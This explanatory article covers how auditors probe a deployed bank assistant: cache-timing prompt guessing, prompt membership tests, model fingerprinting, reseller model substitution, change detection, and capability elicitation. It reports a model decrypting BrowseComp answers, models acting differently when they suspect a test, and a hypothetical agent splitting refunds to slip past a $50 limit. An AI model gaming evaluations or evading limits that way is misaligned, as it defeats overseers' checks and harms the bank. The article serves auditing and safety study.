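A slow reply can suggest that the agent called a tool, but a busy server or long reasoning can also cause the delay. Prompt caching gives a more specific signal, because a reply should start sooner when the provider has already cached the opening of the prompt. If customers share a cache, a tester can send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and see whether the reply starts unusually fast. In a 2025 audit, Gu and colleagues found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across users.

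In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. One account sent 4,096 tokens of random letters, and a second account then sent text with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey did this 250 times in each setup and compared the waiting times with those for entirely new text. A difference counted as a detection only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. Fahey also checked whether the providers reported any cached tokens.

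None of the three providers appeared to share caches between accounts that connected to them directly. Accounts did share caches when they connected through OpenRouter, which by default sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, but not when customers supplied their own credentials.

The timing and the reported cached-token counts often disagreed. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens in every cross-account test, but the timing difference didn't reach the threshold. With Fireworks, the timing difference was clear, although the average wait fell only from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds. In one direct test of Groq, replies using the cache were slower on average than those without it. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Fahey counts it as sharing a cache through OpenRouter because 4.8% of requests reported enough cached tokens, but the study's own rule required more than 50% for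 a detection.

If the tester guessed the opening of the bank's system prompt and got a cached reply, she would know that someone using the same cache, not necessarily the bank, had recently sent that text. Her guess would have to match from the first token. She couldn't repeat it to confirm the result, because her first attempt could have put the text in the cache.

### Checking whether a known prompt is in use

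Suppose the bank gives an auditor a system prompt and says it is the live version. She only needs to check whether the assistant behaves as if it were running that text, without extracting anything. Levin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem under the name prompt membership inference.

An auditor can check by sending the same questions to the live assistant and to a copy of its model running the known prompt, then measuring how much the two sets of replies differ. She then mixes the replies together, divides them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again, repeating this several hundred times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, she concludes that the two systems differ. If they are the same, she will reach that conclusion wrongly about 5% of the time.

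*AgentProv*, a paper on identifying models, contains some evidence on how well such tests detect a changed prompt. It tested five small models, changing only the system message. Model Equality Testing, which compares replies character by character, detected a single-space message on three models and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens on four. A rank-based test called RUT detected the space on one model and the longer prompt on all five.

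Wang and colleagues treat these results as false alarms, because the model itself hadn't changed. For an auditor interested in the prompt, they are correct detections. In a separate check on 36 models with nothing changed, Model Equality Testing raised no false alarms and RUT raised two. (*AgentProv*'s own test compares which tools a model chooses and mostly ignores such changes, so it is better suited to identifying the model.)

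A test this sensitive could reject the right prompt because of a stray space. It could also mistake a change in the model for a change in the prompt, since both text-based tests rejected both models that the researchers had compressed to 4-bit precision. A pass doesn't prove that the prompts match either, because Model Equality Testing failed to detect the 50-token prompt on one model. To use such a test on the bank's assistant, the auditor would also have to know which model the bank runs and reproduce the assistant's tools and the customer data they return.

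| Evidence | What it can confirm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A self-report | The agent made the claim, which may be worth testing | Instructions can cause false denials, and models invent tools |
| Several matching self-reports | The answer is stable | The agent may repeat the same invention every time |
| A refusal that cites a rule | The agent declined this request | The tool may be broken and the rule invented |
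| A steady token surplus | The provider probably added text of about that length | A short surplus may be formatting, and the provider controls the count |
| A cached reply | Someone on the same cache probably sent the same opening recently | The sender may be someone else, including the tester, and waiting times vary for other reasons |
| A test of a known prompt | The live service answers differently from the copy | A different model can look like a different prompt, and a pass can miss a real change |
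| A credit on the statement | Somebody or something issued a refund | A clerk or a nightly job may have issued it |

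## Identifying the model behind the service

To check whether the bank's assistant is running a known system prompt, an auditor has to try that prompt on the same model, so she needs to know which model the bank uses. Operators often don't say, and those that do may only be repeating what a supplier told them. Suppose the bank says its assistant runs on GPT-5, which it rents through a reseller because that is cheaper than going to OpenAI.

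Identification means working out which known model is running, and the auditor needs a list of candidate models to do it. Verification means checking whether the service runs the model the bank named, which requires a trustworthy copy of that model. Change detection means checking whether the service still runs what it ran last month, whatever that was, and for this the auditor needs her own earlier recordings.

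### Why the name matters

Many of an agent's weaknesses come from its model. According to *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), an attacker who knows which model an agent uses can download a copy, if the weights are public, and use its internals to design an attack. If they aren't public, she can practise on the vendor's own interface, where the target's operator won't notice her attempts. Knowing the model can also save an auditor time, because she can look up how often it invents tools or obeys planted instructions and test for its known problems first.

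Those published results apply to the bank's assistant only if the bank is running the model it named. The same problem affects the published results, because researchers also use resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers that had used at least one of 17 resellers that don't document where their models come from. If a reseller served a different model, a safety score in one of those papers describes that model instead of the one named in the paper.

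### Matching replies to a list of known models

Models often name the wrong developer when asked what they are, as several of JustAsk's targets did, so the auditor can't rely on asking the assistant. Of all the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested, only an early version of Mistral 7B could state exactly which version it was.

A wrong answer can still be useful if the model gives it consistently. The smallest Phi-3 model identified itself as GPT-4, while the medium-sized ones correctly answered Phi, so the error helps distinguish them. LLMmap applies this idea to other kinds of question. A good probe gets very different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts and settings. Pasquini and colleagues tried questions about a model's training, harmful requests (because models word their refusals differently) and messages that mix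 languages. From about 50 probes, they selected eight that worked well together.

A small neural network identifies the model from the eight replies. The researchers trained it on simulated applications with many different system prompts, and it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. This version of LLMmap always picks one of the 42, even if the service is running something else. Another version converts the replies into a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the closest signature in a database. A tester can add new models to the database without retraining the network, and a signature far from all those in the database may mean that the model isn't there.

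LLMmap did much worse in a recent test on more realistic services. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) put 12 models behind 18 configurations, including long system prompts written for real assistants, and tried to identify each model from 27 candidates. LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time, and their own method, AdaptPrint, was right 80.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

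AdaptPrint begins with a question about the service's own subject. At the bank, it might ask how a customer with an irregular income should choose between two accounts. It then compares the service's answer with the candidates' in three ways:

- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it. The right model should continue much as the service did.
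- The service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the service's first answer as context.

The match is the candidate whose answers are closest overall to the service's in wording and meaning. The service's hidden prompt affects its first answer, so giving the candidates that answer puts them in a more similar position to the service without the tester needing to recover the prompt. With three starting questions, the test sends the service only six messages and costs about four cents in total.

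Relevant questions are also less likely to trigger a filter. In a separate check, a filter for off-topic messages rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 questions, compared with 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

Some of AdaptPrint's advantage comes from how LLMmap was set up for the comparison. LLMmap scored 36.6% with reference replies collected under one general system prompt. When the researchers added references from the other configurations to LLMmap and cut the list to 12 candidates, LLMmap scored 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%.

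The right model may not be on the list, so AdaptPrint can also return "none of these". It accepts the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unlisted models, but also more correct matches. Li and colleagues don't report any tests on agents that call tools. Those agents' answers also depend on what the tools return, so AdaptPrint could be less accurate at the bank.

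### How a two-sample test works

In verification, the auditor checks whether the service behaves exactly like one candidate model. A single reply isn't enough, because a model's replies to the same question vary randomly. A two-sample test compares many replies from the service with many from a trusted copy of the candidate, called the reference, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

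The test needs a number for how far apart the two sets of replies are. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the similarity of two replies to the same question is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is then:

distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

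As an invented example, suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the service, but a reference reply and a service reply match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, a reference reply and a service reply would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

To judge whether a distance of 6 is large, the auditor can use the shuffling procedure described earlier for known prompts. If 6 is larger than 95% of the distances between randomly shuffled sets, she rejects the claim that the two models are the same.

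The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured power mainly against quantised models, whose weights the provider has stored at lower precision to save money, and models that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median power was 77.4%.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Testing each one cost less than $1. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and that some of the 11 were further from the real model than a different model would have been. A large distance therefore doesn't show that a provider has swapped the model, because a badly configured copy can be further away.

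The test does worse on some small models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, about the same as rejecting 5% of services at random.

### Ranking one reply against a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends each question several times, which costs money and looks unusual. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each question to the service only once. They collect 100 replies to the same question from the reference model, which the auditor runs on her own computer.

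The reference model then scores all 101 replies by how unexpected their words are. At each point in a reply, the model lists the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score depends on how far down the list the actual token is. The auditor notes where the service's reply ranks among the other 100. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of its replies to 100 questions should land in each tenth. If the service runs a different model, too many replies will probably land in one part of the ranking. A standard statistical test measures how uneven the ranks are.

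With ordinary user questions, this method detected 4-bit versions of three small models better than Model Equality Testing did, though only slightly better for Llama. Neither method reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. If the bank's supplier had quantised its model to 8 bits, the auditor would probably not find out from either test.

The ranking method is also less sensitive to trivial differences in the text. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Because of this, Model Equality Testing detected a difference every time, but only 21% of the time once the space was restored. The ranking method detected a difference 19% of the time with the space still missing.

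The ranking method works only if the auditor can run the reference model herself. She can do this with Llama or Mistral but not with GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI hasn't published.

### AgentProv: which of several equivalent tools a model picks

Tests that compare text also react to a hidden system prompt, which produces false alarms for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has changed. Some agents return only a tool call, with no text to compare.

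AgentProv compares models by the tools they choose. Given several tools that do the same job, different models prefer different ones, probably because of differences in their training. Wang and colleagues wrote templates that each contain an everyday request and a few interchangeable tools. In one, the user wants to schedule a team meeting and the model can choose among calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. The order of the tools changes randomly between queries, so a model that always picked the first tool would not appear to prefer a particular name. Calling no tool and writing a malformed call also count as choices.

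The standard test uses 20 templates and sends each one 50 times, or 1,000 queries in total, which typically costs well under $1. The auditor does this for the service and for a trusted reference. She then calculates how often each model chose each option and puts these frequencies in a long list, φ. The distance between the reference R and the service S is:

T = ‖φ_R − φ_S‖²

To calculate T, she subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. Here is the calculation for a single template with three calendar tools and invented counts:

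| Tool | Reference, out of 50 | Service, out of 50 | Difference in share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_event` | 30 (0.6) | 10 (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| `schedule_meeting` | 15 (0.3) | 30 (0.6) | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| `add_event` | 5 (0.1) | 10 (0.2) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | | T = 0.26 |

To check whether 0.26 could be due to chance, she pools the 100 choices, divides them at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates T. With these counts, the random groups would give a T of about 0.025 on average, so 0.26 is roughly ten times what chance would produce.

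The full test shuffles the choices within each of the 20 templates, adds up the results and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the service. (In the full test, φ gives each choice as a share of all 1,000 queries, which makes every share 20 times smaller and T 400 times smaller. The 0.26 becomes 0.00065, which happens to be about the average distance between two Qwen3 models of similar design.)

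Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv on 36 open-weight models. It told apart all 630 possible pairs and never judged a model to be different from itself. It also told apart all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models, using OpenAI's own service as the reference. It needs many samples to do this well. With 20 templates and only five samples of each, it told apart 65.6% of the 630 pairs.

Both text-based tests also separated all 630 pairs, so AgentProv had no advantage there. It did better in the experiment described earlier, in which the researchers changed only the system prompt of five small models. With three short prompts on each, AgentProv wrongly rejected the model in 1 of 15 tests (7%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) for Model Equality Testing and 8 of 15 (53%) for the rank-based test.

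The difference between the methods is large, but the 7% is a rough figure. It comes from one false alarm in 15 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 32% at 95% confidence, even assuming the tests were independent. The longest of the three prompts was also only about 50 tokens, while a commercial agent's prompt can have thousands. When the researchers added instructions from a production agent framework to six models, AgentProv wrongly rejected two of them, Model Equality Testing four, and the rank-based test all six. The false-alarm rate for a prompt like the bank's could therefore be well above 7%.

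AgentProv also missed some real changes. The researchers quantised two models, and AgentProv accepted 8-bit versions of both, as the text-based tests did. It also accepted a 4-bit version of one of them.

The auditor couldn't use AgentProv through the bank's chat window, because she has to supply the calendar tools herself. The bank could use it to test the reseller, or give her access to the reseller's interface so that she could. She would also need a reference she trusts to compare the results with. She can run her own copy of an open-weight model or use OpenAI's official service for GPT-5, but there may be no such reference for a private model that a supplier has trained for the bank.

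If AgentProv rejects the service, the auditor knows that the service's tool choices differ from the reference's. This doesn't prove that the reseller has substituted another model, since different instructions or settings could also have changed the choices. Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter with all three methods. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints that had shown a token surplus, a sign of a hidden prompt. But it also rejected three of the four without a surplus, so hidden prompts can't explain all of its rejections. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running, so it isn't clear which method was right.

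### What resellers serve

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The researchers extended LLMmap to cover these models and used it to find the closest match to each endpoint. Eleven of the 24 (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official service did.

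To estimate the error rate, the researchers ran the same method on six of their own endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the ones serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in a set of 24, so the 11 it flagged are far too many to be chance. However, the resellers may have used hidden prompts or settings that the researchers' endpoints didn't have, which could have raised the false alarm rate.

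Some of the 11 mismatches also look more suspicious than others. Only four involved a model from a different company. In two others, the method identified a more expensive model than the one on sale (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, so the method may have confused related models.

Two resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, more closely than any other model on the list, but the match was poor. The endpoints were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4-9B's stored fingerprint, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. They also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which is difficult to believe of such a small model.

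Model Equality Testing also rejected both endpoints on two sets of questions, so they evidently behaved differently from the official GPT-5. The bank therefore has good reason not to rely on them, but the result is weaker evidence that GLM-4-9B was answering. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it.

An endpoint can also match the right model and still perform much worse. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.8% for the official service. Their answers were also less harmful under one technique for getting round safety training, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness compared with 0.90 for the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or sharply reduced the model's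 reasoning to save money. An auditor who confirmed the model's name and then relied on published results would have been wrong about both its ability and its safety.

These findings cover three resellers that the researchers chose partly for their popularity, so the 45.8% is not an estimate for the whole market. Resellers that disclose their sources may do better. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own service and found no differences.

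### What gateways serve

A gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface and one bill. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They sent 55 problems in mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each, and asked for every answer in a fixed format with the reasoning steps listed separately. For each model, they trained a classifier to recognise its replies from features such as whether the answer was right and the number and length of its reasoning steps.

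This approach classifies each reply separately, so it can show how consistent a gateway is. With OpenAI's official service, the classifier attributed 97% of GPT-5's replies to GPT-5. One gateway matched that figure, three others were above 90%, and another was at 89%. The worst gateway was at only 13%.

We can't infer from the 13% what share of requests the gateway sent to GPT-5. It might have sent none, if the classifier sometimes mistook a substitute for the real model, or all of them, if hidden instructions or shortened prompts changed the replies. Intermediate figures are even harder to interpret. A gateway with 48% could be sending half its requests elsewhere, or all of them to a model that resembles GPT-5 about half the time.

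The researchers also held 25-message conversations in which the user stated a preference, changed it and later asked the model to recall it. The official GPT-4o answered correctly in all five conversations, but the model behind one gateway did so in only two. A weaker model would explain this, and so would a gateway that silently dropped earlier messages to save money, but Lin and colleagues can't tell which from outside. Either would be a problem for a bank whose assistant has to remember which charge a customer is disputing.

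### Has the service changed?

Change detection compares a service with its own earlier behaviour, so the auditor doesn't need to know which model is running or have a trusted copy of it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) divides the task into an initialisation stage, when the auditor records how the service behaves, and a detection stage, when she checks it again. The first recording has to predate the change, so she can't start using this method after she hears of a problem to find out whether the service had changed.

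She could use any of the two-sample tests for this, but checking every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that report the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. The method sends a single letter, asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes requests in groups and on different machines, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests. It then compares the averages from two periods with the same kind of shuffling test.

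At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The cheaper check is also more sensitive, and in tests on small models it could detect a single step of further training.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. The method doesn't show what changed. New weights, a new system prompt or different hardware would all trigger it, and an auditor might not care about the hardware. She can use the method as a cheap alarm and run slower, more specific tests when it goes off.

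Changes to the system prompt alone can matter a great deal. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A test designed to ignore system prompts, such as AgentProv, might have missed all three.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter reported these probabilities. The bank's chat window doesn't report them, so the auditor would have to save a set of ordinary replies each month and compare the text. She should choose questions whose answers don't depend on her account, because otherwise she could mistake the effect of a new transaction for a change of model.

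### When one name covers several models

In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some of their messages were going to a different model. OpenAI had not announced this, but it then confirmed that it was testing a routing system. The system could switch to another model for a single message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects.

Most of the tests above assume that one model answers everything. AdaptPrint, for example, assumes that the model stays the same throughout a probing session. An auditor who tested GPT-4o that September with questions about mathematics or calendars might have found a perfect match and been right about the model that answered them. But she would not have learned which model was answering users in distress, where the choice of model probably mattered most.

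Routing also makes these tests easier to cheat, because a provider that recognises the probes can send them to the genuine model.

The bank might route messages to different models for an ordinary reason, such as using a cheap model for questions about opening hours and a better one for disputed charges. If a sub-agent handles refunds, it could run on a third model. An auditor who wants to know which model decides on refunds should therefore send her probes during a conversation about a disputed fee, then repeat them in a conversation about something else to see whether the match changes.

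## Measuring what an agent is able to do

An auditor who has worked out the model, tools and permissions of the bank's assistant still doesn't know how much the assistant can do with them. An agent's capability is what it can achieve with its tools and permissions when someone prompts and equips it well. Elicitation means getting the agent to show the most it can do.

### Two assistants with the same tools

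Suppose a second bank's assistant has the same two tools, `list_transactions` and `issue_refund`, and the same rules. A customer asks each assistant to check every fee from the past three months. The first requests the whole period at once, receives several hundred records and finds one duplicate fee. The second requests one week at a time, notes each fee as it goes, and finds four duplicates. The two assistants could differ this way while running on the same model if the second bank's software lets the model keep notes and the first bank's doesn't.

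A more capable agent may also combine permitted actions in a way the bank didn't foresee. Suppose the ledger compares each refund with the $50 limit but doesn't add up refunds of the same fee. When a customer asks for a $90 fee back, a less capable assistant might request $90, get an error and apologise, while a more capable one might work out that two refunds of $45 would both pass.

The second assistant might still apologise, because splitting the refund would defeat the purpose of the limit. Its refusal would reflect its inclination, meaning what an agent tends to do with the abilities it has. A tester who gets two apologies can't tell which assistant was unable and which was unwilling. The difference matters to the bank because new instructions or a persuasive customer could get the unwilling assistant to split the refund.

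### Why a score is a lower bound

Let S(e) be an agent's average score on a task with setup e, which covers the prompt, the software, the tools, the budget and any extra training. The agent's capability, C, is the highest average it could reach with any setup:

C = max S(e), over all possible e

A tester can try only some setups, so the best average she finds is at most C. If she later tries a better setup, the score may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

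A score can also be too high. If an evaluator tries twenty setups once each and reports the best result, part of that score is probably luck, so she should run that setup again and report the new score. The model may also find a shortcut. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Doing so takes considerable skill, but not the skill BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

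### How much the surrounding software matters

The software around a model, often called a harness, determines which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests and how much of a long conversation the model receives (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

Some of the clearest measurements of a harness's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the vendor's own features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long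 conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

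With the Standard harness, the effort setting made a difference of 45 percentage points, but with the adapter it hardly mattered. A tester who had only the Standard harness would have concluded that the model needed more reasoning effort, when better memory would have helped much more. More effort didn't always help, since the model did worse on low effort than with reasoning turned off. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves, so thorough elicitation doesn't always cost more.

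The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before either model came out. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with that setup, The Decoder reported. OpenAI blamed the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off older parts of the conversation, so the model kept losing what it had learned about the game. ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup without vendor-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to rank models by the Standard score, but the higher score is the better guide for an auditor who wants to know what a model can do.

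Teams other than the model's developer can also find a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an existing score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games, so the kit's effect could be smaller than the difference between them.

### Tools, attempts and budgets

Tools let a model hand off the parts of a task it does badly or slowly. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a sandbox for running code, and the model wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

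The number of attempts matters because agents often succeed only some of the time. In April 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, getting through 22 of the 32 steps on average. At a 30% success rate, a tester who tried only once would probably see a failure, but five independent attempts would give her an 83% chance of seeing at least one success. However, the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%, and at the low end of that range five attempts would give her only a 29% chance.

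It also matters how the tester counts successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking ability, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small challenges at least once. For a different set of longer scenarios, the evaluation reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Solving a challenge at least once is the more relevant measure for a thief, who needs only one success, while a bank that wants its assistant to find duplicate fees every day needs the average.

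Agents can also fail because they run out of time or tokens. AISI's charts for the April attack show progress with limits of up to 100 million tokens. Its February estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If an agent is still making progress when it reaches the limit, its score depends partly on that limit. Readers can check for this on a chart of progress against tokens used.

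The other two methods are prompting and fine-tuning. A tester could improve the prompt by telling the bank's assistant to check one week at a time. Fine-tuning trains the model further, for example on worked solutions to similar tasks, and can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't.

An ordinary customer controls few of these levers:

| Lever | A customer in the bank's chat window | An auditor who rents the same model directly |
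|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Her own messages, but not the system prompt | Her own messages and the system prompt |
| Attempts | As many as the bank tolerates | As many as she can pay for |
| Time and tokens | Within the bank's limits | Within the vendor's limits |
| Surrounding software | None of the bank's, though she can automate her side of the chat | Whatever she builds |
| Added tools | None | Whatever she builds or connects |
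| Fine-tuning | None | Only if the vendor offers it |

The auditor in the right-hand column first has to identify the model. She can then build copies of the bank's two tools, fill them with invented transactions and measure how many wrong fees a well-equipped agent finds. If her copy finds four and the live assistant finds one, the bank's software or instructions are probably limiting the model. The copy's result would describe what the bank's assistant could do after an update rather than what it does for customers now.

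### Reporting the effort

These choices can triple a score, so a score is hard to use unless the report states them. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize makes the harness clear by reporting Standard and Provider Adapter results separately and labeling each one. AISI discloses the budget by stating its token limit. An auditor reporting on the bank's assistant would also need to give the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, how she counted successes and which safeguards were on.

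She should also say how long she had to test the agent. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's simulated networks, the speaker explains that AISI often has only a short window to test a model before release. A low score after a few hurried days may mean only that the testers didn't have time to find a good setup.

### The hacking test that customers can't repeat

Test conditions can be far from ordinary use, as AISI's latest results show. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one in April and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

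In the test described in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who stopped every run after 12 hours would have missed most of the successes.

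Several conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in much the same position as an attacker who had already gained a foothold. Other conditions may have made the task harder, such as the lack of internet access, which meant the models couldn't download anything they needed.

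AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what these models can do once they have a foothold, but no run started outside the network, so the results don't establish a minimum for their ability to break in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes because, as AISI acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

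AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not the system ordinary customers get. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work. Thesis9 also describes a more permissive version that OpenAI offers only to approved security users, with monitoring. If a customer asked the public version to attack a network and it refused, she would learn about her own access but almost nothing about the model AISI tested.

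### The deployed agent and the model beneath it

The bank's assistant is also a different system from the model the bank rents. If the tester asks it to write a program that scans a network for weaknesses, it may reply that it helps only with banking. Its instructions or a filter could produce that reply regardless of how well the underlying model can write such a program.

If an assistant writes a working program despite its instructions, the model can evidently write one, unless a tool did the work. Similarly, if a bank's fraud software finds duplicate fees and the model only passes on the list, the result is evidence of the software's ability rather than the model's.

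AI developers have a particular reason to test the underlying model without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards if a system could enable serious harm without them. A test with the safeguards on wouldn't show whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

Because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, a developer may have to act before it has proof that the model is dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level and had expanded testing of its safeguards. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, since AISI later reported that both Astra models' results supported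 the Critical rating.

### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements assume that the model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. A model may do worse if it suspects it is being tested or guesses what the test is for. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models showed less ability on safety-focused tests than on capability-focused ones.

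Anthropic has measured how often suspicion of this kind influences its models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a specific choice or action, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

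Those figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting this. They also come from white-box access, whereas the bank's tester could notice suspicion only if the assistant mentioned it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose had large effects in opposite directions. These results suggest that making a test realistic may not be enough if the agent misunderstands what the tester wants, although they concern safety decisions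 and the effect on a test of pure skill could be different.

### Is it enough to test what users can do?

Most of this is irrelevant to some audits of the bank's assistant. Customers can't remove the filters, change the harness or fine-tune the model, so these audits need to cover only what customers can get from the product as it is. For example, if the bank wants to know whether its assistant gives customers correct answers about fees this month, testing the live product with realistic questions is better than testing the model beneath it.

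The user an auditor is worried about may be much more skilled than she is. A fraudster can have an agent question the assistant for hours, keep notes between chats and adapt its approach. JustAsk extracted system prompts this way, and it recovered more with ten attempts than with three. An auditor who sends a few dozen messages by hand is measuring what a casual customer can do. To find out what a fraudster could do, she would need similar software and a similar budget, and even then the fraudster might think of something the auditor hadn't.

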